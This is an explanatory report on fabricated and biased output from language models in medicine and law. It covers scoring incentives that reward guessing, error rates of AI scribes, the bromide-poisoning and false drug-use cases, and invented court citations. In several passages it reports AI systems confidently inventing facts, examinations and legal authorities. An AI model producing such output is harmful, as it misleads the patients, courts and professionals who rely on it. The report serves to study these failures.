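# Harm from fabricated and biased AI output in medicine and law, and who answers for it

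## What hallucination and bias mean, and how a wrong output reaches a person

Large language models are AI systems that write text in answer to a request. Doctors use them to draft notes and look up treatments; lawyers and officials use them to find precedents and summarise files. The text usually reads well whether or not it is correct. Some of it contains false statements, invented sources, or advice that changes with who seems to be asking. When a professional relies on such text, the error can enter a medical record or a court file and affect somebody who never used the AI.

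*Black Box Warning* describes a 2023 test in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote a treatment plan for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan was detailed and orderly, but it recommended starting antiretroviral drugs at once. A randomised trial had already shown that patients with this infection die more often if they start those drugs immediately than if they wait. The test put no patient at risk. In the same year, a lawyer in New York filed a brief in a real case that he had prepared with ChatGPT, and most of the court decisions it cited did not exist.

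### Definitions and borderline cases

A hallucination is output stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the source it is meant to report, so even a true statement can be a hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text. The date is a hallucination if the model was summarising that text, but not if it was answering from general knowledge and the date is right. The distinction matters when the text is a patient's history, because a note might record a smoking habit that the patient has but never mentioned, and be correct only by chance.

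Fabrication is a hallucination that invents something, such as a court case, a symptom or an event. Misrepresentation means citing a real source for something it does not say. The two can be hard to separate. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, reprint a legal writer's complaint about an answer from ChatGPT on the duties of judges. The chatbot misrepresented Rule 2.3 of the American model code of judicial conduct by attributing a sentence to it when the closest wording is in Rule 2.5(A). It also attributed a quotation to a comment on the rules, but the quotation appears in none of the comments to either rule. Both labels fit this second error because the cited source is real and the words are invented, and the legal writer was also unsure what to call it.

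An omission is the absence of a relevant fact from a summary or note. It is an error but not a hallucination, because the text contains nothing false. However, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) counts some omissions of crucial details as hallucinations, on the ground that they give an inaccurate picture of the source. Whether a missing fact makes the text false can also depend on the heading. If a record lists four drugs and a summary names three, the missing drug is an omission under the heading "drugs discussed today", but under "complete list of current medication" the same list is false.

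Output is biased when it differs between groups of people without a relevant justification. There is a justification for asking a 30-year-old woman, but not a man, about pregnancy before an X-ray. But suppose a model reads identical descriptions of chest pain from a man and a woman, and recommends tests for him and rest for her. Fact-checking each answer separately might find no error, because the bias shows up only when the two are compared. Bias and hallucination can also occur together. Wachter and colleagues list disproven medical prejudices among the inaccuracies that models produce. A false claim about how a group's bodies work is a hallucination, and it leads to biased output when a model relies on it to advise members of that group.

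### Why a language model guesses

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, then the software picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a vast body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text supplies only examples of fluent language, without labels of true and false.

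In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked what errors this procedure should produce even if every training sentence were true. Their answer depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays do not. When the researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

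The mathematics compares writing with an easier job, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Take a test set that is half true statements and half random errors, and let the model do the sorting, by counting as valid any statement to which it gives a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart, at that threshold, from the frequencies in the training text. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates, and ordinary pretraining reduces δ. So if a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it will sort them with an error rate close to one half, and nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong. A related result covers rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training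 text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Docket numbers and the details of minor judgments look like facts of this kind.

Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives this stage because of how developers score models. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right, and a right answer earns 1 point. If a wrong answer loses no points, a guess scores 0.1 on average, which is better than the 0 for "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, which is worse than abstaining. In general, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, a guess has a positive expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (The paper prints 2 for that case, but its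 formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI published figures for two of its 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy alone. But if a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 3 and declining scored 0, o4-mini would average −2.01 points per question and GPT-5-thinking-mini −0.56.

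This explanation is probably incomplete. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the joint paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". Missing knowledge is also only one source of error. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the medical literature, cites a study in which more than 64% of the hallucinations involved reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. That figure comes from one dataset, but a model that combines correct facts badly needs a different remedy from one that guesses a date.

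Researchers disagree about whether developers could eliminate hallucination. Cossio reports a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate. The proof assumes that every possible input has exactly one correct output, then constructs a set of correct outputs that differs from the model's for at least one input. Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion with the counterexample of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Both arguments can be sound, because a system that can't answer every question correctly can still decline to answer some. Developers therefore have some control over how often a model abstains, which bears on who is at fault for a false answer.

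### From the input to the affected person

Errors can start with the input. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's speech-recognition system, Whisper, is more likely to insert words nobody spoke when there is silence or unclear speech. A typed question can also lead to an error if it assumes something false. Wachter and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted, although he had not been. The chatbot mixed up facts about Johnson and Donald Trump, described a scandal and linked to a genuine *Financial Times* article. Clear audio, a complete file and a neutrally worded question prevent some of these errors.

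At the output stage, the developer, who builds the system, and the deployer, the hospital, firm, court or agency that uses it, can connect the model to reliable sources and add automatic checks. One kind of check is to ask the model the same question several times and treat differing answers as a warning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes named the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D). But a model that has picked up a common misconception will give the same wrong answer every time and pass the check. Checks against outside documents catch some of those errors, but Alansari and Luqman note that they are only as good as the documents, and that no single method works well in all conditions.

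The output then goes to a reviewer, the professional or official whose job is to check it before anyone uses it. A reviewer can open the cited judgment or play back the recording. Reading the text alone is a weaker safeguard, since the HIV plan could look sound to anyone but a specialist. The medical review makes the same point about users who lack the time or expertise to verify a fluent answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and check it less than one should, weakens review further.

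Once the reviewer signs, the text becomes part of a record or a decision, and it is harder to tell that an AI produced it. The next doctor reads an invented symptom as a colleague's observation. A second AI system may summarise the record faithfully, and checking the summary against the record will not reveal the error, because the record itself is wrong. Only someone with independent access to the facts can then catch it, such as a pharmacist, opposing counsel, a judge who looks up the citation, or an auditor. The last safeguard is the affected person, who may know better than anyone that the symptom never occurred, but this helps only if they see the text in time and can correct it or appeal.

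### Why published rates disagree

Hallucination rates for leading models in 2026 run from 4% to more than 50%, and a single model's rate can vary across much of that range from one test to another. In a March 2026 test by the company Vectara, in which models summarize a document they are given, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro added unsupported content to 10.4% of its summaries and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 10.6%, according to Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a blog comparison. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures recall without sources, on questions from fields that include health and law. On an earlier version of that test, also in March, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 55% of questions and had a net score of 33 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), so it was wrong on 22%. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided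 by the number of questions the model did not get right, which is 22 out of 45, or about 49%.

| Model | Summaries with unsupported content | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (March 2026) | 10.4% | about 22% | about 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | no figure | about 12% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (late 2026) | no figure | at most about 4% | 4% |

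Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, has the highest accuracy on the current version, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It is wrong on about 12% of questions, but when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. Wrong answers make up 4% of its misses, so it is wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question it does not know the answer to, so a low rate is not an achievement by itself. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

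The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5, by contrast, answers more often when uncertain than its predecessor did. Its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, while its overall result on the same test improved by 7 points. A score that deducts one point per error still rewards any guess that is more likely right than wrong, a threshold that would be reckless for prescribing a drug.

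Measured hallucination rates also depend on how hallucination is defined. *Innovation* (2026) uses a theoretical framework with no notion of truth, in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* cites a medical definition that is based on potential harm and includes misleading advice and faulty reasoning. Models can also rank differently across evaluations. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* ranked GPT-5 first among 37 models for controlling hallucination in a Chinese-language context, while Artificial Analysis (2025) gave GPT-5 a rate more than three times the 28% of Claude 4.5 Haiku. These figures don't carry over to a hospital's AI scribe or a law firm's research tool, which have their own sources and need testing on their own tasks.

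### The dispute over the word

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to the word "hallucination" because it means a false perception, and language models perceive nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for a false memory that someone produces without intending to deceive. De Boer and colleagues agree about text, but find "hallucination" a better fit for speech recognition, where the software processes sound. They use a separate term, "misinformed", for a model that repeats an error in its training data.

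Each term implies something different about who is to blame. "Hallucination" treats the error as a symptom of illness in the machine and leaves out the people who made it. "Confabulation" implies innocence, since a patient who confabulates is not lying. Smith and colleagues use this analogy to argue for human oversight, which draws attention to the reviewer. "Misinformed" suggests that the fault lies with whoever chose the training text.

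Some philosophers prefer the term "bullshit" to "hallucination", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On this view, the same process produces correct and incorrect answers, so a false answer is not a malfunction. But the word implies blame, which is an odd fit for software that cannot care about anything. It better fits people who design a system to sound convincing, or who pass on its text without caring whether it is right. Wachter and colleagues think "bullshit" describes an unconstrained model well but a commercial one less well, because developers train commercial models for truthfulness alongside other goals. *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) calls for terms that identify specific faults instead of blanket moral judgements.

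Wachter and colleagues propose the term "careless speech" for text that looks factual but is produced without appropriate care for truth. Besides hallucination, the term covers omissions, one-sided sourcing and missing signs of uncertainty, and they consider subtle errors more dangerous than obvious inventions. They attribute the carelessness to the companies that provide the models and want those companies to have a legal duty to reduce it. The scoring argument of Kalai and colleagues gives them some support, since a developer who rewards guessing is partly responsible for the guesses. "Careless speech" is less useful for assigning blame when a hospital gives a sound model only half of a patient's file, or when a lawyer never opens the cases cited in a brief.

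## Invented content in medical records and medical advice

Doctors have taken up AI scribes quickly. In a survey published in 2026, 40% of 598 British general practitioners were using one. At Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, 7,260 doctors used scribes in more than 2.5 million patient encounters over 14 months, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Hospitals also use AI to summarise existing records, and patients ask chatbots medical questions.

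Error rates from tests are weaker evidence of harm than a false statement in a real patient's file, because they include mistakes a doctor might have corrected, while the statement in the file got past the reviewer. A documented injury is stronger evidence still, but doctors have published very few cases.

### Error rates of AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, tested AI scribes before putting them on a list of approved products for health-care providers. It sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that all 20 approved products made errors. Nine fabricated information that was not in the recordings, such as anxiety, a referral for therapy, or the finding "no masses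 found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one note, and six missed them in both.

Accuracy counted for little in the purchase. It carried 20 of the 530 available points (4%), while a presence in Ontario carried 159 (30%). Bidders needed 371 points overall, but there was no minimum for accuracy, so a product that scored zero on it could still be approved. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Bidders generated the notes offline, submitted them and attested that they were unedited. But they could have run each recording several times and chosen the best result, so the scores may overstate how well the products perform. Supply Ontario has agreed to introduce minimum scores, mainly for security and privacy, but rejects the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy,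 bias and security more weight.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied an AI scribe in real consultations. Thirty-one doctors at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to use it for two months in 2024. They rated 356 of the 7,545 drafts and graded each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of the rated drafts and omissions in 18%. A further 9.3% contained real remarks that the scribe had misattributed or included by accident. One draft contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it.

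Taylor and colleagues describe 94.7% of the rated drafts as free from significant errors, meaning errors graded 4 or 5. The other 19 had at least one such error, and about a third of all the rated drafts had some fault. If the rated drafts were typical, roughly 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error when they reached the doctor. The study did not measure how many of those errors the doctors corrected.

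Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, made the most detailed count. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these against the transcript, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, many of them duplicates, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

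The scribes made many of these errors when filling gaps in the recording. In one consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and a scribe called the patient Gemzar, the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In another consultation, about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls, including one in which the doctor said that an examination was impossible.

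Some errors are hard to catch by searching the transcript for matching words. One doctor suggested a thumb splint but immediately chose a different brace instead. Two scribes recorded that the thumb splint was fitted.

The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a clinic might supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a verified error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

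### Why the figures differ

Ontario's figures are shares of products, each tested on two notes, while the Davis figure is a share of notes. If every scribe hallucinated in 11.5% of its notes, as the one at Davis did, about 22% of products, or roughly four out of 20, would hallucinate in at least one of two notes. Ontario's evaluators found nine that did, so the difference in units explains only part of the gap. Ontario's recordings may have been harder, its evaluators stricter, or the Davis product better.

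Hallucination rates look much lower when counted per sentence. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. At that rate, a 20-sentence note has about a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination if errors occur independently, and a lower chance if they cluster. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of the hallucinations the clinicians found could have affected diagnosis or management.

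Surveys of staff produce higher figures. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, including medications and drug allergies that nobody had discussed. That figure is a share of staff rather than of notes, and each person had probably seen many notes. Only a fifth of those who reported hallucinations said they were frequent.

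The reviewer's standard matters even more. Fox and colleagues had one AI model judge the same possible errors in 115 of their notes under two instructions. The model flagged 27.8% of the notes when told to reject any finding it could defensibly reject, and 96.5% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. A model from another company flagged 54.8% under the first instruction.

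Some evidence suggests that the strict count is too low. Two clinicians reviewed 13 findings that the strict panel had rejected, mixed in with findings it had accepted, and judged all 13 to be real errors. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever somebody had flagged.

A strict standard also changes the mix of errors found. Checking whether a drug appears in a transcript is fairly easy, but deciding whether a note should have mentioned a particular fact takes judgement. The strict panel upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications and only 6.1% of the proposed omissions, so omissions make up 23.1% of its findings, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. The gap nearly disappears when both studies count the share of notes with at least one omission, which was 15.4% for Fox and colleagues and 18% at Davis.

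The doctors at Davis also worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. They knew their patients, but without a transcript they could easily have accepted a plausible detail that nobody had mentioned.

| Study | Material | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor General of Ontario | 20 products, two simulated consultations each | Medical professionals | 9 products fabricated information |
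| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits | The doctors who saw the patients | Hallucinations in 11.5% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from recorded or scripted consultations | AI models, with spot checks by two clinicians | Verified errors of any type in 31.3% of notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences | Clinicians | Hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences |

### A false entry about drug use

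In 2026 an Australian patient, Rebecca Green, found a false claim about drug use in a letter from her urologist to her family doctor. Cockburn (2026) reported the case for the broadcaster ABC in *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated*. Green had agreed to let an AI system transcribe her first appointment with the urologist, and she read the letter after surgery for kidney stones. She had never taken psychedelic mushrooms, but according to the letter she was microdosing them (taking very small doses), and this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney.

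Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, adds that Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a reference to illegal drugs would affect her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the correspondence, but could not determine how the mention of mushrooms got into it. She thought an error in dictation or transcription was the likely cause. The AI scribe probably played a part, and might have invented the remark or misheard a similar phrase, but the error could also have been human.

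Neither report describes any injury or loss of compensation. The consequences would probably have been worse if Green had not read the letter, but how much worse is conjecture. Her family doctor might have added drug use to her medical history summary, which other clinicians would then have read. The most direct risk of physical injury was that, if the bleeding had returned, a doctor would have had less reason to look for another cause because the letter had already attributed it to the false drug habit.

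An AI summary of Green's file could also have repeated the error about drug use, although there is no sign that this happened. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study that put more than a million prompts to nine language models. The models sometimes repeated false medical claims when these appeared in realistic hospital notes.

The effects on insurance and custody are more speculative. An insurer assessing her claim might have obtained the letter and asked whether drugs, rather than her work, explained some of her symptoms. Her denial could then have looked dishonest, because a specialist's letter contradicted it. In a custody dispute, the other parent's lawyer could have used the same letter to ask for a drug test. A negative result would not have shown that she had never taken the drug. Even a prompt correction might not have undone all this, because doctors can correct only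 the copies they know about.

### Summaries and medical reasoning

Software that summarises a patient's file can misreport the file or overlook parts of it. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, evaluated a summary tool built into Epic, a widely used medical records system. Their preprint covers 706 summaries from seven hospitals, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into single statements and checked them. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements as hallucinations, about seven per summary.

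Yesil Science calls the flagged statements fabricated, which is stronger than the evidence allows. A detector can flag a statement because the tool invented it, because the tool garbled a real fact, or because the detector made a mistake. The researchers checked the detector against doctors on 295 statements from five summaries, and the two agreed on 96.95%. If they disagreed equally often on the rest, the true rate would be between 9% and 15%, but five summaries are a small basis for that estimate.

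The tool also drew on only 5.8% of the available notes on average. Much of the text in hospital notes is duplicated, 54% to 78% according to research cited by Fox and colleagues. That would still leave 22% to 46% as new text, far more than the tool used. Some of the new text would be irrelevant to the current admission, so the 5.8% figure does not measure how often the tool missed something important.

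When the researchers generated two summaries of the same record, they had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time. A doctor who generates only one will not see such differences.

Two smaller hospital trials reached different conclusions. Doctors at NYU Langone in New York tested AI summaries on 100 admissions. Junior doctors edited the AI's drafts less than physicians' drafts, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. A ten-week pilot at Stanford with 11 doctors found that AI summaries had a low potential for harm, TechTarget reports. The Stanford system was custom-built, and the doctors could choose whether to use each summary, so the results may not apply to other tools.

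*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks covering medical reasoning and recall. Some tasks required a model to recognise that a question was nonsensical or that every answer offered was wrong, and others required it to match a medical paper's title to its database number. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models specialised for medicine. Prompting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step raised its share from 87.6% to more than 97%.

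Kim and colleagues conclude that broad knowledge and reasoning ability protect against hallucination better than specialised medical training does. However, the medical models they tested were mostly small, so size could explain much of the gap. The benchmark's usual scoring also rewards guessing, because a wrong answer loses only a quarter of the points a right one gains, so choosing at random among four options gains points on average.

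Doctors who examined the remaining hallucinations traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events. In a separate exercise, doctors checked five models' work on 20 published hospital cases. Hallucination rates reached 24.6% for the worst model when putting events in order, compared with at most 22% when predicting a diagnosis. One answer left out a very high lactate level, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, and this omission could matter as much as an invented result.

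Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians and found that 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so some respondents probably skipped these questions. The survey suggests that clinicians often come across such errors, but the second figure reflects opinions about possible harm rather than reports of actual injuries.

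### Advice to patients

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice usually has no professional checking the answer. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre; the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He developed paranoia and hallucinations, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He recovered after treatment.

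The poisoning is certain, but ChatGPT's role is harder to establish because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a true statement without the warning that would have made it safe. If so, the fault was an omission, which a test that counted only false statements would have missed.

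People can also reach the wrong conclusion using a model that gives the right answer when tested alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to identify a possible condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used their usual methods. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and they did not always pick the right suggestion from the model's answer. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for details, but the gap shows why a model's exam score is a poor guide to how well patients will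 do with it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They gave it 60 cases written by clinicians and varied the circumstances to obtain 960 answers. In cases that doctors considered emergencies, the service recommended care that was not urgent enough 52% of the time. It recognised typical strokes and severe allergic reactions, but did worse with some less obvious emergencies. These are errors of judgement, which can occur without invented facts. The cases were hypothetical, so no patient acted on the advice.

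The wording of a question can make the advice riskier. Researchers at Mount Sinai gave chatbots simulated cases that contained false medical information. Without safeguards, the chatbots repeated or elaborated on it in up to 83% of cases, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A prompt that urged caution lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that answers to questions about treatment or urgency contained much more potentially risky language, such as instructions to act, than answers to neutral questions. It did not check whether the advice was correct. Patients with worrying symptoms are likely to ask about treatment and urgency, so testing a chatbot only with neutral questions could make it look safer than it is.

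### How much injury is confirmed

The bromide poisoning is a confirmed injury that was probably linked to a chatbot. Green's letter is a confirmed false record with no reported injury. The scribe studies could not have confirmed any injuries. Ontario's evaluators and Fox and colleagues used no real patients, and the doctors at Davis rated the harm an error could do but did not track what happened to the patient.

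The number of potentially dangerous drafts could still be large. If the rate of serious errors at Davis had applied to Kaiser Permanente's 2.5 million encounters, about 130,000 drafts would have contained one. This is only an illustration, since the products and doctors differed. Most of these errors probably cause no injury, because a doctor corrects the draft, a pharmacist queries the drug, or the false detail never affects a decision. But nobody has measured how many go uncorrected and affect care.

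Under-reporting is likely because doctors have little reason to report an error they corrected in a draft and cannot report one they missed. The patient may never read the note. Even when someone notices a problem, tracing its cause can be impossible without the original audio or conversation. Green's urologist could not explain the mushrooms, and the doctors in the bromide case had to try to reproduce ChatGPT's answer. This uncertainty can also lead people to blame AI for a human mistake, so some reported cases may not be AI errors.

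Records of editing are weak evidence of whether doctors check the notes. The supplier of the Davis scribe could provide figures for only 960 individual notes, of which doctors had left 14.9% unchanged. An unchanged note might be accurate, or the doctor might not have read it carefully. At the University of California, San Francisco, where about 70% of doctors use a scribe, the software cannot confirm that a doctor read a note before signing it. In Ontario, the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked the notes.

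NHS England, which runs England's health service, tells organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and audit their own notes. But Fox and colleagues point out that it sets no standard for calculating that rate, so two suppliers could report very different figures for equally good products. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found few independent studies of how accurate scribes are.

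Software could do some of the auditing, though it is much better at finding additions than omissions. In a companion study by Fox and colleagues, AI models that compared notes with transcripts scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting missing content, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. To find out how many patients are harmed, researchers would have to keep the recordings, look for errors that remain in signed notes, and follow those patients.

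## Invented law and invented facts in legal decisions

Courts leave better evidence of AI errors than hospitals do. Lawyers file their arguments in writing, the other side has a motive to check them, and judges give reasons for their decisions. So we can trace some fabrications from the AI's output to the person they affected, and ask whether that person would have lost the case anyway.

### Who can catch a fabrication

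Invented law is a false statement about what the law is, such as a court decision that doesn't exist or a made-up quotation from a real one. An invented fact is a false statement about a person or event, such as a job that an applicant never did. Invented law is usually easier to catch, because anyone can look up a case in a public database, and in a contested lawsuit doing so is part of the opposing lawyer's job. The only evidence against an invented fact may be one person's papers and memory, and that person may not see the text until the decision has gone against them.

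Looking up a case shows only that it exists. Sobel, Liu and Park point out that a citation has to lead to a real authority and also describe it defensibly (Legal Theory Blog, *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations*, 2026). In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) give examples of both failures from Pennsylvania. One lawyer cited *Tinch* under a reference number that belongs to a different case. Another cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, which is real, for a point about defamation that the decision doesn't discuss. Finding the second error, a misrepresentation, requires reading the decision. Even an accurately described decision may not support a claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the decision must also apply in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and at that stage of the proceedings.

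Deleting a fake case from a filing can also leave the false law behind. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, invented cases were removed from a filing, but the statements of law they had supposedly established remained. The court called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

How far a fabrication gets in the legal process matters more than its type. While it is only in a filing, the judge can disregard it, and the main consequences are other people's lost time and any penalty the court imposes. Once it is in a decision, people have to obey that decision until somebody notices the error and gets a court or official to set the decision aside.

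### How many filings contain fabrications

The New York brief of 2023 came from *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents, records that the lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. The fabrications never entered a ruling, and they probably didn't change the result, because Castel separately dismissed the claim on the ground that the passenger had sued too late.

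ChatGPT gets fewer citations wrong now than it did when the lawyers in *Mata* wrote their brief, but it has not improved steadily. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT, each of which had been the default for free users, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The GPT-3.5 models, the kind available to the lawyers in *Mata*, invented or mismatched about a quarter of their citations. The best version from 2024 got 1.23% wrong, while GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% wrong. Newer models also put more citations into each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check.

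Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025. It held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The most detailed breakdown, by Vaquill, uses the 10 October version, which had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. Of the American cases, 885 (59%) involved people who represented themselves and 587 (39%) involved a lawyer. Those involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

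Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analyzed 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that solo practitioners and firms of up to 25 lawyers made up 90% of the firms involved. The lawyer at fault acted for the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and for the defendant in 31%. Small practices are common in the United States, so the 90% does not by itself show that their lawyers are more careless. They may also have fewer colleagues to check a draft and less access to research subscriptions. The lawyers in *Mata* blamed their limited subscription.

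Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. This leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, fakes that the judge ignored, and most disputes that settled before a ruling. It also leaves out officials' decisions that never reach a court, and invented facts about people are most likely to stay hidden in those decisions. The American share of cases partly reflects how easy it is to get court documents in the United States. In Britain, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

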